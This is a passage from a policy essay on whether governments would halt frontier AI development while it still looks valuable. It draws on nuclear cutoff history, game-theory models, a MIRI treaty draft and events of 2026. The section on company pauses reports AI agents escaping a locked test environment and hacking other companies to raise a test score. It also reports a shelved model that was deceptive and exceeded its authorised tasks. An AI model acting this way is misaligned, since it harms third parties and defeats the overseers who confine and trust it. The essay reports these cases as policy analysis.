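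These comparisons help identify something governments could control, but they work less well for a surplus. Training does not use chips up. They can train another model afterwards or run the finished one, so a stock of chips is more like an enrichment plant than the uranium inside it. Demand for chips also still exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI.

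A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Each warhead needs its own 4 kg or so of plutonium, but one model can do any number of jobs at once if there are enough chips to run it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One limit it notes is that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the file.

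If copying a model costs almost nothing, counting models makes little sense. The closest counterpart of the stockpile is capability, meaning what the best existing models can do. A frontier halt would stop capability from rising, much as a cutoff would stop a stock of material from growing. But one more kilogram of plutonium does the same job as the last one, whereas a more capable model can do things its predecessor could not. A military that has no use for more warheads may therefore still have a use for a better model.

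### A requirement that moves

American planners derived their plutonium requirement from the number of warheads they wanted. They argued about that number, but the list of targets was finite. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and nobody can list every job a government might want it to do.

The Pentagon has instead defined its requirement by how recent the models are. Early in 2026 it told its AI office to ensure that suppliers could deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, a goal it calls "AI model parity", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) says this will be a "primary procurement criterion". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, expects military AI to be "a race for the foreseeable future", as quoted in Al Majalla's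 *From development to doctrine*.

This requirement rises whenever a company releases a better model, so during a race old models cannot exceed it for long and no surplus can build up. But the requirement is less of an obstacle to a halt than it looks, because the Pentagon wants the best model available, and if every developer stopped, it would already have that model.

Income is a bigger obstacle. More plutonium earned nothing for the governments that made it, while better AI brings in revenue and speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include such earnings in a model of two countries that are both developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country proceeds either at a normal pace or at a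 faster, riskier one. If either of them hurries, both suffer a harm H when AGI arrives. With simpler letters, a country whose rival keeps to the normal pace will do the same if

H > G + n × m

Here G is what the country expects to gain from a better chance of being first, m is the extra income it earns in each round by hurrying, and n is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, n is 9. Suppose G is 5. If hurrying brings in no extra income, as with plutonium, a harm greater than 5 is enough to stop the country from hurrying. If hurrying earns 1 unit a round, the harm has to be greater than 14. If the slower pace earns more before AGI arrives, the income is a reason for restraint. But the model compares two speeds of development, and a complete halt would probably give up more income than slowing down.

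### Would better models stop being worth more?

Returns to further capability might flatten because progress becomes so difficult that each improvement is very expensive, or because improvements come easily but have no use. In the illustrative rule, difficult progress raises c, the expense of continuing. Only a lack of uses lowers b, the gain from having more, so only a lack of uses would amount to a surplus.

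Buyers still have uses for better AI models. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on real work from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The test covered only one small employer with demanding work, but it shows that a better model would be useful there. AI companies are also spending as if they expect to sell better models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. This spending is weaker evidence than the test, because Anthropic could be wrong about future demand and some of the compute runs existing models.

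### Could existing models be enough?

A government might decide that today's models, in large enough numbers, can do everything it cares about. Falling prices make this more plausible. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model got the same score for 0.04 cents a question. A frontier halt would allow new models that were cheaper but no more capable, so costs could keep falling, although some of the research that lowers them might stop.

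Other measurements show a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted prices fell by about 52 percent a year, compared with 92 percent for a 13-fold fall. Zhu's estimate changes considerably when he excludes tests whose questions the models may have seen in training. He also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models "reason" at length before answering, and the extra text offsets the lower price of text.

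The two results are probably compatible. The work models did last year has become very cheap at the same quality, but many buyers have moved to more capable models that use more resources. If existing capability were enough for these buyers, we would expect them to have taken more of the savings.

A fixed level of AI capability could meet some government needs, such as translating documents or processing tax returns. Other needs depend on what a rival has. For example, a system for defending computer networks is good enough only until an attacker gets a better one. Existing models could be enough for these needs if the rival also stopped development, much as navies needed fewer battleships once other navies stopped building them. No country could reach this position alone, and unlike the American and Russian surpluses, it would disappear as soon as the rival resumed.

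### Capability that nobody has put to use

Users may also take years to make full use of existing models, and better ones might add little in the meantime. The best evidence comes from software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted successive AI coding tools with similar developers a year earlier. The gains from the tools shrank at every step towards a finished product.

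| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Saved batches of code changes | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Released versions of software | 30% |

More new apps have also appeared in most of the four large marketplaces studied, but people did not spend more time on new apps overall, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months after launch.

Demirer and colleagues think that human work, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release, is holding back the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both count equally at a given stage, an assumption made here only for illustration, the output of that stage is

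Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−⅓)

where X is what the AI supplies and H is now the human effort. Suppose both start at 1 and human effort stays there. Doubling X raises output by 21 percent. Increasing X tenfold raises it by 26 percent, and no further increase, however large, adds as much as another percentage point. At that stage, more AI output really is close to a surplus.

The limit holds only as long as people have to do the other half of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Whether or not this lowered the quality of the software,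 the shortage of reviewers gave the company a reason to want AI that could review well.

A lag in use therefore has two opposite effects on b. It makes another model of the same kind less valuable, and it makes a model that could take over the missing human work more valuable. The lag may also be shrinking. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, and Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year. For now the lag mainly means that a short halt would sacrifice less than it seems to, because companies and governments could go on gaining from existing models. Those gains would run out during a halt of twenty years, though a halt of a year or two would use up only some of them.

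### Does a lead decay like tritium?

A trained model can be stored as well as plutonium can. Its file does not decay, and the model can do the same work in ten years. But the advantage of having a model that others lack fades. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best freely downloadable models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

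Prices give a rough idea of how fast the advantage fades. By Roodman and Bye's figures, the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, halving in about two months. Two years later, it takes more than five months to halve. Tritium, by comparison, has a half-life of 12.3 years. The prices are for using a model, so they do not measure how quickly a rival could train one. A military advantage may also last longer than a commercial one.

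The comparison with tritium also fails because tritium decays whatever anyone else does, whereas a lead in AI shrinks as others catch up, and a halt would change how they do so. If a halt forbade only models more capable than the best existing ones, followers could still catch up, and the leader would lose its whole advantage. A production cutoff in the 1960s would have frozen the American lead, which is largely why Moscow refused. A limit on compute would be more like a production cutoff. Epoch AI puts the computing capacity of a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of that of the world's largest, in Tennessee, and China would hardly agree to freeze such a gap. Hatz reports that researchers draw the same lesson from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

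Tritium could stay in surplus for years because the American arsenal was shrinking faster than the gas decayed. A lead in AI fades much faster than tritium decays, and no government's demand for AI is known to be shrinking. A country that relies on its lead has to keep developing AI, whereas a surplus would let it stop producing for a time.

### A danger to whoever builds it

The two technologies differ most in r, the harm that production may do to the producer. Plutonium plants could poison workers and land, but the plutonium could not act against the government that owned it. People who fear a loss of control over AI think that a sufficiently capable system might pursue its own goals and that its developers might be unable to stop it. If they are right, r grows with capability and could become large enough to justify a halt while b is still high. Danger to the developer would then be a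 reason to halt, as surplus was in the nuclear case. Unlike sanctions relief or oil shipments, that reason would not depend on what another government continued to provide.

However, a country that halts alone may lose the gains from further development and still face most of the risk, because an AI beyond anyone's control could also harm countries that had stopped. By contrast, an accident at Savannah River would have done most of its damage nearby, so closing the reactors removed the danger to the people around them.

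*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the web forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, works this out for two sides that could build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If neither builds it, nothing changes. A side that builds it and keeps control gains W, and the other side loses the same amount. With probability q the builder loses control, and both sides lose D. If the rival holds back, holding back is better than building when

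q × D > (1 − q) × W, or q > W / (W + D)

For a joint halt to be worthwhile, q has to exceed 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. If the rival builds anyway, holding back is almost never worthwhile in this model, because the author assumes that one builder is as dangerous as two, so stopping only lets the rival win. The author concedes in a comment that the result changes if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, since every additional builder would then add to the danger. Abraham and colleagues also find that a country should hurry if its rival does, because it bears the shared harm either way.

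Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful about one state stopping alone. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. It shows how harmful a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, for a state to prefer pausing.

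| | Equal rivals | Leader with an 88 percent chance of winning | Its follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | 1.6 | Always pauses | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good, two equal rivals can keep to a joint pause, but neither would pause alone. If one rival is clearly ahead, it would pause, but the other would race to overtake it.

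The figures for pausing alone generously assume that a state that pauses can still win. If two rivals are equal and one pauses while the other races, the one that pauses has an 18 percent chance of winning. That describes careful development more than a halt. If a state that stopped had no chance of winning, the formulas would give the same result as the LessWrong post, and stopping alone would never be in a state's interest. The 15 percent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

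### Three observers and one rule

Suppose three advisers to the same government disagree about AI. One expects large gains, one fears a rival, and one expects a catastrophe. Under the illustrative rule, the government continues developing AI as long as b + a is greater than r + c. Here a is the loss from stopping while a rival continues, so a verified joint halt removes it. The numbers are invented.

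| Adviser | b | a | r | c | Halt alone? | Halt with a verified partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects large gains | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3 | No (14 > 5) | No (10 > 5) |
| Fears a rival | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | No (11 > 5) | Yes (3 < 5) |
| Expects catastrophe | 6 | 6 | 20 | 3 | Yes (12 < 23) | Yes (6 < 23) |

None of the three advisers thinks the country has a surplus, since b is well above zero in every row. The adviser who expects catastrophe wants to stop despite putting b twice as high as the adviser who fears a rival does.

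The adviser who expects large gains has probably counted too much in b. Existing models would stay in use during a halt, and the software studies suggest that much of their value has not yet reached finished products, so b should include only what better models would add. If existing models would deliver more than half of the 10 units, b falls below 5 and this adviser should accept a verified joint halt. The adviser could reply that people are now the bottleneck and that only better models will remove it. How much this matters depends on how long the halt lasts.

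The adviser who fears a rival has a high a and a low r, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that these do not go together. Superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that is when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. If a stays at 8, r should perhaps be 10 instead of 2. The case for a joint halt then becomes much stronger, at 3 against 13. The calculation overstates how much the case for halting alone improves, because the rival's AI would be just as dangerous. To defend a high a, the LessWrong post quotes a 2024 warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Followers have caught up within about a year so far, but Aschenbrenner was writing about a time when AI rapidly improves itself, for which there is no record.

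The adviser who expects catastrophe has little evidence for a figure as high as 20, since no such catastrophe has happened. Even someone who accepts the figure can object that a lone halt would not prevent all of that harm. If 15 of the 20 units would come from the rival's AI anyway, stopping alone saves only 5, and continuing is the better choice under the rule, at 12 against 8. A joint halt would save all 20. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, yet proposes a global agreement instead of a lone halt, on the ground that others will carry on if only the cautious stop. With these numbers, a lone halt makes sense only if it removes more than 9 of the 20 units. A country far ahead of its rivals might achieve that, because they would need longer to build anything as dangerous,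 but a country already behind would hardly reduce the danger by stopping.

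## Would any government halt frontier AI while it still looks valuable?

A government that halted frontier AI today would be giving up something it still wants. Sceptics think no leading state would do this. Others think shared danger, or the threat of attack by a rival, could replace surplus as a reason to stop. Events in 2026 offer a first test of these views, because the American government and the leading AI companies several times held back models or research they valued.

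### The case that nobody will stop

Colin Gray's paradox, that the states with most reason to limit their weapons are the least willing to do so, applies readily to AI. The United States and China lead the field, and the distrust that would make a limit useful also makes each doubt that the other would keep it. Downs and his co-authors' argument supports a milder prediction, that the two countries may well sign an agreement but it will require little of either.

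Some of the people who build AI are sceptics too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading developer, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. In the illustrative rule, this amounts to a high a, a high b and a modest r. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible, so his opposition depends on an estimate of the danger. Anthropic would lose a great deal of income from a pause, which is a reason to treat that estimate with some caution.

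Calling a halt "infeasible" goes further than the historical record supports. North Korea and Iran stopped making nuclear material they still wanted, although they did so under pressure from stronger states, and nobody can press the United States or China as hard. The nuclear test pause of 1958 is a better precedent, because both superpowers stopped testing while they still expected to want more tests. This is some evidence that great powers can stop for a while, but it offers little support for a halt lasting decades.

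### A treaty that relies on fear

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a halt that could last decades. MIRI is an American research group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods could wipe out humanity. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on leaders becoming frightened enough to stop while they still want what AI offers. The United States and China would lead a coalition and hold the first seats on its governing council.

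The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Existing models would stay in use, so the agreement resembles a production cutoff, but its limit is lower than what developers have already used in training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so repeating that run would be illegal.

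Inspectors would enforce the limit by watching chips. Governments would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible working speed, 16 of them would reach the banned level in

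10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years. A cheat would have to be very patient or hide many more chips. The same 16 chips could pass the monitoring threshold in a week, so the lower limit would be much easier to evade.

Better methods would also erode the limit. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's runs of 9 × 10²⁴ after two years and 2.43 × 10²⁶ after five. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall at that rate.

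MIRI therefore wants to ban research that would make general AI more capable. Intelligence agencies, whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers would provide evidence of any violations. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes the ban more feasible to enforce, but research ideas are still far easier to hide than reactors.

At first, inspectors would need continual physical access to the chips, and the draft concedes that this could leak sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman found that the same worry has blocked arms control agreements. Chips that could prove how their owners were using them would help, but the technology is at an early stage.

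The agreement would last until its members judged AI safe to develop. One condition might be a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A state that left early would gain little freedom, because the draft's export controls on chips are aimed mainly at non-members. If it then worked towards superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the work. These penalties would make MIRI's halt firmer than a nuclear moratorium, which a government can end with an announcement, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

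MIRI acknowledges that its draft would give up the American lead in AI. In the 1960s a cutoff would have frozen the American lead in fissile material, and Moscow refused. Under MIRI's terms Washington would have more reason to refuse, so it would have to fear AI more to accept. In 2025 MIRI thought that neither government was worried enough, and it proposed starting with confidence-building measures.

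An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither closely matches a frontier halt, because the first lets five states keep nuclear weapons and continue making material for them, and the second requires its members to destroy their stocks. A fissile material cutoff is much closer, because it would leave existing stocks alone. But it is an awkward precedent for a treaty, because governments have never agreed on a cutoff treaty, and most of the states that stopped production on their own already had enough material.

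### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that major powers will deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. This deterrence would not depend on trust or a treaty. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The authors say they are not advocating attacks but describing a situation that may soon exist anyway.

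In the illustrative rule, a threat of sabotage lowers the expected gain from continuing. The adviser in the previous section who expected large gains had b + a at 14 and r + c at 5. If s is the chance that a rival wrecks the project before it pays off, and a wrecked project is worth nothing, the government stops when

(1 − s) × 14 < 5

which requires s to be above 64 percent. The rival would have to be able to stop the project almost two times in three, and the government would have to believe it.

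*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and had the means to sabotage it. The precedents it cites include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These precedents are not encouraging, since Iran went on enriching uranium and North Korea now has dozens of warheads. Neither country could hit back as China or the United States could.

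*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But it warns that projects may become resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. That would leave only the threat of a missile strike on a data centre, which is much more dangerous and less believable. The case for sabotage as a substitute for surplus as a reason to halt is therefore weakest when AI companies have good security, which they need for other reasons.

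### Letters, accords and calls

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

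The letter did not stop any work, and its signatories gave up little by signing it. OpenAI supported it in equally conditional terms, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* makes the best argument for such a letter, which is that companies and governments that have not prepared will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to do it by much worse means. The nuclear record gives this some support. Eisenhower wanted a cutoff in 1956 but would not stop production until an inspection system was working, and nobody had one.

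Two later agreements also had no effect on the pace of development. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

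In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement required little, so the absence of the two leading countries is a poor sign for anything stricter.

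Chinese leaders have called for caution and cooperation. At Davos in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that needs reliable brakes before anyone can accelerate with confidence. That July Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither speech called for a halt. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country can develop.

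### Models withdrawn or held back

The US government went further at home. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales, and it was up to the government when to end the order, but the order applied only to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones.

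*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda complained that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the practice to a secret regulatory regime.

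This is surprising because *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the president's approach to AI as accelerationist. A government can evidently favour rapid development and still block a particular model that worries it. The interventions matter to the prospect of a frontier halt mainly because they show that Washington can make a leading company comply within days. They are weaker evidence of whether it would use that power on every company at once, for years.

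In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without a government order. It had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

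OpenAI gave up the income from a model it had already paid to develop, and only OpenAI could reverse the decision. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so OpenAI may have wanted this one less than the model's capabilities suggest. The decision delayed a release, but OpenAI continued development throughout and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

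### Two companies pause their own training

OpenAI paused its own model training in July after its AI agents escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

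This was a real halt to development, although only at one company, and it happened for the reason MIRI expects governments to act on. OpenAI wanted better models as much as before, but it had just seen that its own system could do harm. The pause was probably short, since OpenAI was preparing to release another model by September. Altman also said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

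Anthropic's pause did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Amodei published a new essay and announced that the company was delaying pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve the next one. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes both measures and notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14.

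Anthropic lost time to the delay, though it could use the idle chips to serve customers. Investors did not seem to mind, as its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. But the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Anthropic was able to wait partly because it was ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had described it in September as winning the race, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader pauses more readily than an evenly matched rival.

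### Why not just slow down?

In September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had already asked the companies why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and he reportedly saw a political ploy behind them (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies design to protect themselves from competitors (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

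Anthropic's two waiting periods suggest an answer to Sacks's question. The company will wait 14 days while its competitors carry on, and it says it would accept 60 to 90 days if the law bound them too. If it means both figures, it would wait four to six times as long once its American rivals had to do the same. Most of its haste would then come from *a*, the loss from stopping while a rival continues, and a joint limit would remove that loss.

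The larger figure may not be a sincere proposal. In 1961 American officials backed a cutoff they expected Moscow to refuse, and a company can more easily support a strict law if it expects Congress not to pass it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Anthropic's 14 days and its delayed training run are better evidence, because the company has already committed to them.

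An American law would not bind Chinese developers. How much ground the wait would lose to them depends on how useful the new model is for research. If it makes research s times as fast, a wait of T days costs

T × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress, because the work done at the old speed during the wait would have taken only T/s days at the new one.

| Speed-up from the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
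|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 5 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | About 9 days | 60 days |

By one estimate, Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Suppose a Chinese company that far behind did not wait but otherwise kept pace. It would catch up after three generations of models if each made research 1.5 times faster, and within two if each made it three times faster. So waiting loses more of the American lead as AI gets better at building AI, which is also when Amodei thinks waiting is most necessary.

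His September plan tried to deal with this by seeking coordination with China while keeping the export controls that limit China's supply of chips. The controls might preserve a large enough lead to make waiting possible, but they also make an agreement harder to reach, since China would have to accept a slower pace while behind and short of chips.

### The pause in cryptography research

The most striking intervention of 2026 concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secret. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption. The companies confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). According to VandeHei, they have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute.

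The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. It wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused, but Reuters reported that Anthropic had shelved the work in October and that Google had stopped too, in November (as relayed by 杨, 2026, *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*).

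The NSA must have seen some value in the research, since breaking codes is part of its job. Its plan for a small team suggests it wanted to control the capability and keep it from others. That makes the pause weaker evidence that the government was willing to give something up. Still, the companies stopped work their own researchers wanted to continue, and they did so at the request of a government that usually urges them to go faster.

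Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the results, so fear of a rival was, unusually, a reason to stop. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted in the Reuters report, also pointed to China but argued against stopping, because foreign companies can do the same research without restrictions and nobody can monopolise a mathematical discovery. Both arguments are reasonable. A pause helps if China would otherwise steal the results, but does little if Chinese researchers are about to make the same discovery.

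The companies leaned towards Soghoian's view. In their joint statement, they noted that "American labs are not the only research labs" and announced no pause. They did reportedly restrict access to their cryptographic research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*), and they reportedly will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NSA is considering firmer rules, which could require security clearances for sensitive work and limit what commercial users can look for, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Until such rules become binding, the companies can start again when they choose.

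This pause has a natural end, because the discoveries will be much less dangerous once most of the internet has switched to new encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. A general halt to frontier AI would have no comparable end point, because nobody knows how long the alignment problem will take to solve or how to tell when someone has solved it.

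### What each event stopped

| Event in 2026 | Effect on AI development | Cost | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None; a statement | Very little | The signatories |
| White House accord and Paris Call | None; voluntary promises | Some testing and oversight | Each signatory |
| Order against two Anthropic models | None; withdrew finished models for 19 days | Lost sales | US government |
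| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None; held back a finished model | Lost sales of a flawed model | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training pause | Halted training at one company | Lost time | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Held up one model by at least six weeks | Lost time | Anthropic |
| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | None yet; a proposal to Congress | None yet | Congress, if it passed the law |
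| Cryptography pause | Halted one line of research for weeks or months | Little income, but delayed research | The companies, unless the NSA's rules become binding |

### Which substitutes for surplus have appeared

Danger to the developer or its own country has had the most effect so far. It prompted OpenAI's training pause, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the NSA's request. In each case somebody had found a specific problem, either a breach, a failed test or a mathematical weakness, and a company could respond to it without accepting that AI in general was too dangerous to develop. That probably made the decisions easier, but it also kept the responses short or narrow, because a company that fixes a specific problem has no further reason to wait. MIRI needs leaders to fear something that has not happened yet, and to keep fearing it for decades.

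Public fear has not yet led to any limit on AI. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. A much smaller petition against nuclear testing in 1958 helped bring about a pause within the year. But by then fallout had already injured people, and Eisenhower took the public's fear seriously, whereas Sacks dismisses the fear of AI as a panic.

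The United States and China have no mutual limit on frontier AI, and most of what one would require does not exist either. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, which could teach inspectors how to check a developer's work. But these evaluators examine an American company with its consent, and they give Beijing no assurance about what Washington is doing.

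Export controls put pressure on China, but they come without the offer of relief in return for restraint that worked for a time with Iran. Amodei would keep the controls while asking for cooperation. MIRI's draft comes closer to offering something in return, since it suggests attracting reluctant countries with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That might persuade a country with little AI of its own, but it would be a modest reward for the two countries that already have the most.

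The desire to save money helped hold the battleship treaty together, but financial incentives work against a halt in frontier AI. Although a halt would save the expense of training, companies would lose the sales of better models, and MIRI accepts that industry and financial markets would suffer.
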